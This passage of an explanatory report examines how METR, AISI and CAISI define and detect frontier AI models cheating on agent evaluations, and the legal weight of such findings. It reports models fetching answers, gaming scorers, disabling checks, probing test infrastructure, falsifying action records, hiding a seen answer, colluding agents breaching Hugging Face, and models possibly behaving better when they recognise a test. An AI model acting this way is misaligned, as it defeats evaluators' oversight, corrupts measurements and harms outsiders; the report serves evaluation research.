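# Legal and institutional standing of findings that a frontier AI model cheated

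## What does it mean to find that a model cheated?

A cheating finding is an evaluator's published statement, with evidence, that a named AI model cheated on a test. Most findings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best known come from bodies outside the developer, the company that trains and sells the model. Three of these bodies matter most in the United States and the United Kingdom: METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a US nonprofit; the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK government; and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Department of Commerce office that has since been renamed. All three use "cheating" in a technical sense that is weaker than the everyday one and differs somewhat from body to body.

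### How an agent test works

The findings mostly come from agent evaluations. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, describe these as tests of whether a model can use tools over many turns to solve a complex problem, such as debugging software or uncovering a security flaw. The evaluator writes a task and its rules, and sets up a computer environment for the attempt. A program called a harness (or scaffold) passes the task to the model, runs the commands the model writes and returns the output. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. An automatic scorer then marks the result. The attempt leaves a transcript, which records the model's actions and outputs along with any visible reasoning, or "chain of thought".

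The scorer usually checks only the result, not how the model got it. In many cybersecurity tests, for example, the model has to hack into a simulated system and find a "flag", a secret string of characters. The scorer only compares the submitted string with the correct one.

CAISI gives an example of how this goes wrong. Cybench is a set of 40 such challenges from past competitions for human hackers, and walkthroughs of many of them were online. OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded some walkthroughs, searched them for "HTB", which matches the format of the flag, then found a flag and submitted it. The flag was correct and the scorer recorded a success, but the attempt didn't show whether GPT-5 could have broken into the system, which the challenge was meant to test.

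Hamin and Edelman class this as solution contamination, in which the model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. It can happen without internet access. CAISI discovered that agents had found one Cybench flag in an accessible configuration file that contained it by accident. Solution contamination is distinct from training-data contamination, in which the model was trained on the test material, and it can occur even when the test is newer than the model, because an agent can look up the answer.

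Their other category is grader gaming, in which the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, OpenAI's GPT-4o had to use a particular vulnerability to make a server hang. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The scorer gave it credit because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real past bugs in open-source software, OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair code in which an internal check was failing, but it disabled the check instead.

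Researchers often call this behaviour reward hacking, a term from AI training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains that training reinforces whatever scores well, but the scores only stand in for what people want, so a model can learn strategies that score highly without achieving it. *Background*, a companion page from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, adds that a model may carry strategies from training into later tests.

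### Three definitions

METR stated its definition of cheating in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gives AISI's definition, and Hamin and Edelman give CAISI's.

| Evaluator | A model cheats when it... | What the evaluator has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| METR | improves its performance by "exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment" or by using strategies that the task disallows | a bug or a prohibition, and a gain from exploiting or ignoring it |
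| AISI | goes outside the task's scope or does something "explicitly disallowed by the rules", so as to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit | the scope or the rule, and an action outside it |
| CAISI (Hamin and Edelman) | exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement" | what the test was supposed to measure, and a solution that did not demonstrate it |

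If a model breaks a written rule and gets a better score by doing so, all three bodies would probably call it cheating. Cases without a written rule are harder. CAISI once ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install software the tasks required. OpenAI's o3 used that access to fetch the current version of the code it was supposed to fix, in which someone had already fixed the bug. Under CAISI's definition this is cheating whatever the instructions said, because the result no longer measured the ability to fix bugs. Under AISI's wording it counts only if reading the newer code was outside the scope of the task, and a developer could fairly reply that the evaluator had given the model internet access. METR's wording falls between these, since it is arguable whether an internet connection that the evaluator deliberately switched on is a "bug".

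CAISI and AISI also differ on whether to count failed attempts. CAISI's definition requires the model to have solved the task, and the rates that Hamin and Edelman published cover only successful solutions. CAISI separately describes "unsuccessful cheating", such as guessing at flags, which models did often but never successfully. AISI counts attempts. In one of its tests, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The model found no solution, so its score was not inflated, but the act was plainly out of scope and AISI treats it as a stark case of cheating. Percentages from AISI and CAISI are therefore not comparable as rates of the same behaviour.

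The definition of cheating also affects what a finding is useful for. Evidence that a model broke an explicit rule is relevant to whether it will stay within limits that a customer sets. Evidence that a measurement was invalid is relevant to whether the score means anything, which is sometimes a bigger worry. For example, METR estimated that the length of software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time was about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. NIST also points to unfairness between models, since a loophole penalises whichever model keeps closer to the intent of the instructions.

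None of the definitions requires dishonesty. AISI applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent", and reports that models which acknowledged such an action often described it as allowed, potentially because they had misunderstood the rules. NIST goes further and declines to analyse whether the model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was off limits; for the validity of a test only the evaluator's intent matters. METR's definition contains no mental element either, though METR separately reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed misbehaviour. The common core is thus that a model improves, or tries to improve, its test result by breaking the rules or exploiting a flaw in the test, whether or not it meant to deceive. A reader who takes "the model cheated" as an accusation of fraud has read in more than the evaluators assert. (Whether anyone must prove intent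 in court depends on the legal claim.)

### The model, the harness and the developer

People also say that "a model cheated" when the cheating was somebody else's. There are at least three situations to keep apart.

In the examples above, the model cheated unprompted. AISI notes that nobody had specifically prompted any of its models to cheat. Kanishka Narayan (2026), the UK's minister for AI, gave Parliament a similar account in *Artificial intelligence update* of several incidents that summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. Narayan said that people set the task and usually some rules, and the agent alone decided how to do it.

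A harness can also supply the answers, in which case the model may do nothing improper. Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark that ranks AI agents, describes such a case in its *Leaderboard integrity update*. The company QuantFlow had entered an agent, Pilot, whose set-up included the folder of tests for each task. QuantFlow said it had included the folder by accident when porting its code. Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.

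A company can also game a benchmark on purpose. OpenBlock stored encrypted Terminal-Bench solutions in the program of its agent, OB-1. Terminal-Bench removed the agent from its ranking, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. A developer could get a similar effect by training a model on the benchmark's answers, though benchmark material can also end up in training data by accident.

Terminal-Bench calls a model's use of a loophole "reward hacking", while METR, AISI and CAISI call it "cheating". Terminal-Bench scores that attempt as zero. It reserves "cheating" for a more serious offence, in which a submitter alters the benchmark to the agent's advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks, and it removes the whole submission. Anyone who quotes a finding in a contract or legal complaint therefore needs to check whose definitions it uses.

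The line between cheating and reward hacking is not always clear. ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing itself a file of notes, and on several occasions it fetched the solution from the internet and put it in the file. Terminal-Bench listed this among its instances of cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking, rescoring those attempts to zero. ForgeCode's engineers had designed the note-writing step, but the score doesn't show whether they had also designed the lookup or the model inside the agent initiated it.

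The first legal question is whether the developer or the model cheated. Laws place duties on people and on organisations such as companies, and an AI model is neither, so nobody can sue it or fine it. When a company hides answers in its agent, a court or regulator can examine what its staff knew and whom they misled. When a model looks up a flag unprompted, no person chose that act, so holding the developer responsible requires a link to its own conduct, such as how it trained the model, what it knew about the behaviour, or what it told customers about a score it had reason to distrust. Training is a plausible link. AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and its rate of attempted cheating, and infers that the specifics of training substantially shape the behaviour. But this general inference about models falls well short of showing that a given developer was careless.

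*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, and that the law does not target those who create and shape those systems. This suggests that the link between a finding that a model cheated and its developer's liability can be loose at present.

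The evaluator's conduct also matters. If the evaluator leaked a configuration file or left an internet connection open, that was a human mistake, and a developer contesting the finding will probably point this out.

### What kind of bodies make these findings

None of the three evaluators (METR, AISI and CAISI) can issue a binding ruling or impose a penalty. Their findings have legal effect only if another body, such as a court, a regulator or a purchasing authority, chooses to rely on them.

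METR is a private organisation with no official powers. Donations pay for most of its work, but it does not accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR had so far not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. METR lists AISI as a funder, so two of the three evaluators have a financial tie, which matters when someone presents their findings as independent confirmation of each other. METR also warned against interpreting its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information.

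AISI is a government body without statutory powers over developers. Its official mission, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The Prime Minister transferred responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that "AISI is not a regulator". AISI relies on developers' cooperation to test models. The committee points out that this cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when public and company safety assessments differ, as they could over a cheating finding.

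CAISI, an office within NIST, is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published work on cheating carries the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office's tools as voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards. It also tasks the office with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is unusual for an office that tests American companies' products.

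CAISI gets access to frontier models through agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI can test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. NIST describes what follows from a bad result as "voluntary product improvements".

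Transformer's mid-2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government took the model offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision. AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers, but Transformer judged it more influential within its own government than CAISI is within the federal government, with almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

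CAISI's independence is also less settled than its place in a standards agency suggests. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI's responsibilities had no basis in statute when Transformer wrote. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a bill to give them a statutory basis cleared the House Science Committee on 25 June 2026. According to Transformer, the bill would in effect let CAISI continue its current work with a little more money and a more secure existence.

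## What have evaluators found so far?

CAISI published the earliest of the main findings in late 2025 and reported very low rates of cheating. Most rates published in 2026 are much higher. Newer models probably account for some of the difference, but the studies also counted different things, so their percentages can't be compared without some arithmetic.

### How often models cheat

CAISI built an AI tool to search for cheating in transcripts of tests it had run for other purposes. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three AI models read each transcript, along with a list of known cheats and information about the intended solution, and rated their confidence in any detection from 1 to 10. CAISI counted detections with an average rating of at least 5, and human reviewers validated each successful case of cheating that it reported.

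Hamin and Edelman report that models solved at least 0.3% of all runs on Cybench by cheating, and at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, models solved at least 0.1% of all runs by looking up newer code and at least 0.2% by gaming the scorer.

These averages hide large differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each made one attempt at 498 tasks. The 0.2% rate of gaming the scorer comes entirely from o4-mini, which did so on five tasks, or 1% of its runs. The 0.1% rate of lookups comes from two by o3. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases from GPT-5, one from o3 and none from any other model. CVE-Bench results depended more on the test's loopholes than on the model. The benchmark had only 15 tasks, and several models from OpenAI and Anthropic found ways around the same few. Anyone interested in one product therefore needs the count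 for that model and some idea of how easily the test could be gamed.

Unsuccessful flag-guessing on Cybench was far more widespread. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found successful cheating far more often than CAISI did. Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of the runs that passed involved cheating. Kouremetis compares this with CAISI's 0.3%, but CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, including failures. On average the models passed 41.5% of their runs and solved 26.1% honestly, so cheating produced a pass in about 15% of all runs. That is still about 50 times CAISI's rate on Cybench. Newer models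 are a likely reason, since the only models CAISI caught successfully looking up Cybench solutions, o3 and GPT-5, were among the most recent and capable in its archive.

Instructions reduced the cheating but did not end it. Kouremetis's strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The measured propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more with the warning than without it. The methods also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure.

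Scores on coding tests seem to depend a lot on whether the model can look up the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro runs for Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool. Like SWE-bench Verified, this test uses real bugs that people have already fixed. In 63% of the tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max solved, it had retrieved the existing fix. Its scores dropped sharply once Cursor restricted internet access and sealed the code's history.

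AISI's study of July 2026, which counted attempts, covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on AISI's cybersecurity tests, and an AI monitor read the transcripts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
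| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

If each model was run 475 times, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably too large to be due to chance, though the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The rates are lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed cases.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models mostly cheated by attacking systems outside the task or searching the internet, while Anthropic's got around the restrictions of their test environment. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge the results include no successful cheats. The findings therefore don't mean that its published scores are inflated by 8 to 14%.

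For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article that argues for mandatory testing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents the 16% as a minimum and counts it among apparently successful runs on long tasks, so it is more comparable to Kouremetis's 37.1% than to CAISI's or AISI's rates.

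The Frontier Risk Report also documents 44 incidents in which agents overreached, deceived their operators, or both. In one, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer and then widened its stated margin of error so that its result would not look "implausibly tight". METR drew the incidents from system cards, companies' private reports and its own tests. They can't be used to calculate a rate because there is no count of how often agents behaved properly. METR concluded overall that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

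### How far cheating can distort a score

The effect on a measurement was clearest in June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR rates models by their 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. To measure this, METR has models attempt a large set of tasks that people have also completed, and uses the human testers' times as the measure of difficulty (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR then estimates how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reports the task length at which that chance reaches 50%.

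METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model hid exploits in its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon three times, treating the cheating runs differently each time:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
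|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported; the estimate is beyond what the tasks measure reliably |

The data are the same in each row, and the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest.

Counting cheating runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures assumes it couldn't have done the tasks honestly. The runs don't show whether it could have, so the 11.3-hour estimate, which counts them as failures, may be too low. It may also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Dropping the runs avoids the assumption but leaves no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about the model's limit. The resulting interval is therefore very wide,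 with an upper end of more than five years of full-time human work.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, so it judged how dangerous the model might be from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgement was probably reasonable, but because the cheating had spoiled METR's own measurement, METR relied more heavily on evidence from the company whose model it was checking.

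METR also cautions that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Kouremetis's experiment suggests the same. A cheating rate describes a model under particular instructions, and another evaluator acting in good faith could get a different rate.

### Cheating that harmed an outsider

In July 2026, AI agents that were trying to cheat on an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified vulnerability, and the instructions said that any other approach would fail.

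OpenAI described the incident in a technical report. The agents were supposed to work in a closed environment, but on 8 July some of them reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran code on 41 production workers of its dataset service, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked one other outside service. Hugging Face disclosed an incident on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its own role on 21 July.

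Earlier signs had appeared in May, when agents in training began leaving each other messages on an internal server. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing the same server, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July, added new protections and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the escape. It has since acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

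OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at the company and examined about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

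The agents were trying to cheat. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and to have cared less about stealing the answers. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit through the specified vulnerability, and many of the agents were already confident that they had such a task, for which an answer key would be of little use. OpenAI's account has a slightly different emphasis, describing agents that looked for models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks.

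Impossible tasks also led to the AISI case in which a model tried to reach AISI's own systems. Test designers who accidentally leave such tasks in are therefore partly responsible for what the model does, though they did not authorise it.

Most cheating findings leave open whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule, but here the agents' written reasoning is fairly clear. Wijk and colleagues report that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents took risks that would probably make them fail their own task to get information for the others. Many also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions because they wrongly believed the scorer would check it. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified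 entries. The entries the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators can't rule out having missed subtler ones.

The incident is limited evidence against a product on sale. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model had the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI also defined the period under investigation and supplied the data. Wijk and colleagues had far too much data to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught several of its errors and expect that others remain.

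The incident also raised concerns about other evaluators' tests. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### The newest models

Some published rates are much lower for OpenAI and Anthropic models released since September 2026, but these rates come from a developer, a start-up and an independent researcher, not from METR, AISI or CAISI.

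After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model, that GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and a model can do well on such a test without being equally reliable elsewhere.

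Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up, launched a public tracker in December that covers more developers. Its reward-hacking test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reward-hacked in 62.8% of scenarios. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, also gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for SpaceX's Grok 4.7.

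Gray Swan's definition is broad enough to include an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. That is careless or worse, but it isn't cheating on a test in METR's sense, so 62.8% can't be read as the share of Gemini's scores that are false.

Low cheating rates may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

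On peralice's wider set of tests, which was still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Gray Swan gave both models a score of 4.1%. peralice at first thought some of the cases against Fable 5.2 were grading errors because the model's description of its work sounded honest, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

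METR had raised a related worry in June. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, because they might have learned to evade detection. A fall from 48% to zero could reflect better training, but the rate alone can't rule out evasion.

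### What the findings led to

CAISI's review mainly led it to change its own tests. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that coding tests now run fully offline, while cybersecurity tests allow software installation and access to approved sites. CAISI also rewrote its instructions after discovering that the old ones didn't prohibit looking up Cybench solutions online or require models on CVE-Bench to use the specified vulnerability. Some of the runs that CAISI counted as cheating may therefore have broken no stated rule, which makes them poor evidence that a model disobeys instructions. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that CAISI later contributed its methods to a joint paper with AISI and other evaluators on how to review transcripts.

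METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did not keep the model off the market. In November METR released an updated time horizon measurement, which according to Newsroom America adds tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Longer tasks raise the measurement ceiling that made the 270-hour estimate meaningless, but evaluators still have to decide how to score a run in which the model cheated.

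AISI tightened the security of its own systems after the attempt to reach them. It has also said that checking for cheating delays evaluators' results, at a time when faster releases put them under pressure to hurry. AISI would prefer developers to train models not to cheat, though it notes that the behaviour was already known more than a year earlier and may not be easy to remove.

The Frontier Risk Report has so far been used mostly in advocacy. Secure AI Now cites it in urging Congress to require outside assessments of the models that companies use internally. No federal framework required such assessments when Secure AI Now made its case.

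The Hugging Face incident had the largest consequences for a developer. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, and published a plan covering security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Its promises included tighter network controls for its research systems, regular automated security testing, and more monitoring of agents' written reasoning. In November, California sued OpenAI over the incident.

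## How can an evaluator show that a run was cheating?

To report that a model downloaded the answer in one run, an evaluator needs a single well-documented transcript. If the report says that the model cheats in 14% of its runs, the evaluator also has to know how many cheating runs the search missed and how many honest runs it counted by mistake. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the purpose of an analysis sets its burden of proof. For a rare and serious event, a few confirmed incidents may be enough, since people can check each one by hand, but establishing a rate takes much more evidence.

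### Finding suspicious runs

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, describes two ways to start looking for cheating. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with open-ended scores, METR looked for implausibly high scores. This only catches successful cheating, and METR found far more cases when it read every run on the tasks concerned, because many attempts had failed. On HCAST, whose tasks are often pass or fail, a cheating run's score looks like any other run's, so METR had an AI monitor read the transcripts.

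METR compared the monitor and the score check on one set of RE-Bench runs. Both methods caught the same two cases, the monitor alone caught two more, and the score check alone caught one. If the methods were independent, the estimated total would be about six cases, including one that neither caught, though an estimate from five cases is very rough. Both methods also raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose which runs people should read.

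Other warning signs include a model succeeding in suspiciously few steps, or solving hard tasks while failing easier ones. Both come from *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere.

A monitor works better when it is given the intended solution. This made CAISI's reviewer models significantly more reliable, especially on hacking challenges, where designers hide flags in many different ways. CAISI began with deliberately "overzealous" reviewers, which reported any internet search or any success that departed from the expected solution, and then narrowed the criteria as people checked the reports. Dubois and colleagues also recommend making the monitor cite the relevant passage, since monitors sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. They recommend retesting the whole set-up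 whenever the evaluator changes the monitor's underlying model.

### How many flags are correct?

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of cheating runs (its sensitivity) and 2% of honest runs (its false positive rate). The share of its flags that are correct depends heavily on how common cheating is. Here is what happens with 10,000 runs:

| | If 5% of runs are cheating | If 0.3% of runs are cheating |
|---|---|---|
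| Cheating runs | 500 | 30 |
| Cheating runs flagged | 450 | 27 |
| Honest runs | 9,500 | 9,970 |
| Honest runs flagged | 190 | about 199 |
| Total flags | 640 | about 226 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 70% | about 12% |

CAISI reported the lower rate as a minimum for successful cheating on Cybench. At that rate, honest runs outnumber cheating runs by more than 300 to 1, so wrongly flagging 2% of the honest runs would produce most of the flags. An evaluator who published the raw share of flagged runs would report 2.3%, more than seven times the true rate.

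This monitor is somewhat more accurate than real ones. METR (2025) tested monitors on the fully human-reviewed part of MALT, its collection of 10,919 transcripts labelled for reward hacking, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and similar behaviour. When set to wrongly flag 5% of honest runs, the best monitors caught 80 to 90% of the bad ones. With those error rates, slightly under half of all flags would be correct if 5% of runs were cheating, and only about one in 20 if 0.3% were. Monitors could do worse on new cases, because MALT contains few natural examples of bad behaviour and many of the prompted ones are obvious.

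Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen cheating run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Monitors with similar AUCs can still catch different shares of cheating at the same false-positive rate. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) compared a small trained detector with a large language model acting as judge, and their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.947 and 0.951. When each was set to flag 5% of honest runs, the detector caught 83% of the cheating and the judge caught 71%. An evaluator should therefore report a monitor's error rates at the threshold used for the finding.

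The false positive rate also depends on which honest runs the evaluator uses to measure it. An agent that fails honestly may try odd things and look more suspicious than one that succeeds. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore reports false alarms on honest failures separately, and found that a more capable monitor was better at telling these failures from reward hacking. One of its preset success criteria still allowed false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures. That rate may be acceptable for research but would be far too high for a public accusation based on flags alone.

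An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the raw figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a standard formula to AI judges, which amounts to:

true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the first column of the table, the monitor flagged 6.4% of runs, and (6.4 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) gives the true rate of 5%.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it, which come from a limited sample. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that correcting for the automatic scorer's errors shrank one difference between two experimental conditions from 11 percentage points to 3, with an interval from −15 to +20. The correction also fails completely when a monitor flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a rate of zero from an AI judge puts no limit on the true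 rate without independent human data. So a report that a new model never cheats needs evidence that the monitor would have caught that model's way of cheating.

AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false positives, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases of cheating that people had found. Its published account gives neither the false positive rate nor the miss rate. AISI's reported cheating rates are lower bounds, as it calls them, only if misses outnumber false positives. With the illustrative error rates above, about 9 of the 37 flagged runs from Claude Mythos Preview would be honest, and the model's true cheating rate would be 6.6%, below the 7.8% that AISI reported.

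### Reading the run against the rules

Next, a person reads the flagged runs. METR found this easy when the agent explicitly described its strategy. Otherwise, the reader sometimes had to know the task well and read the code carefully to tell whether the agent was cheating. Dubois and colleagues recommend that readers not know what the monitor decided or what result the researchers expect. When the label is a matter of judgement, they also recommend using several readers and measuring how much those readers agree.

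Someone should also read a sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag, since this is the only direct check on what it missed. The sample has to be fairly large. If 300 unflagged runs are read and none show cheating, the rate among unflagged runs could still be as high as 1%, more than three times CAISI's Cybench rate. (When no cheating is found, the upper 95% limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs read.) In MALT, METR presumed that 8,229 unchecked runs were honest, and estimated from its reviewed set that about 6% of those labels are wrong.

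The reader then has to compare what the agent did with the instructions it received. These can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider may each add some, as Kirgis and colleagues note. The written rules may also differ from what the evaluator meant. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench barred models from looking up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the target software's source code. A model that downloaded it broke the rule as written, but CAISI would not have wanted to call that cheating. When CAISI clarified its instructions, its review tool produced fewer false positives.

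Some runs stay ambiguous even after careful reading. In one of METR's coding tasks, agents often assumed that the environment contained the answers and wrote code to read them, but it contained none. METR counted this as reward hacking, while admitting that it was unclear whether trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating. METR left another task out of its results because models used programming operations that the instructions banned, and it couldn't tell whether they were breaking the rule to score better or had forgotten it. I think publishing such decisions matters more than getting them all right, because readers who disagree can then redo the count.

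The evaluator then classifies the attempt by recording whether it succeeded, which rule or design assumption it violated, and whether the run counted towards the score. Kirgis and colleagues advise first checking how much of the cheating occurred in passed runs and how much in failed runs. If nearly all of it occurred in failed runs, it did little to inflate the score, although it may still be evidence of how the model behaves.

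### What the model's own words can prove

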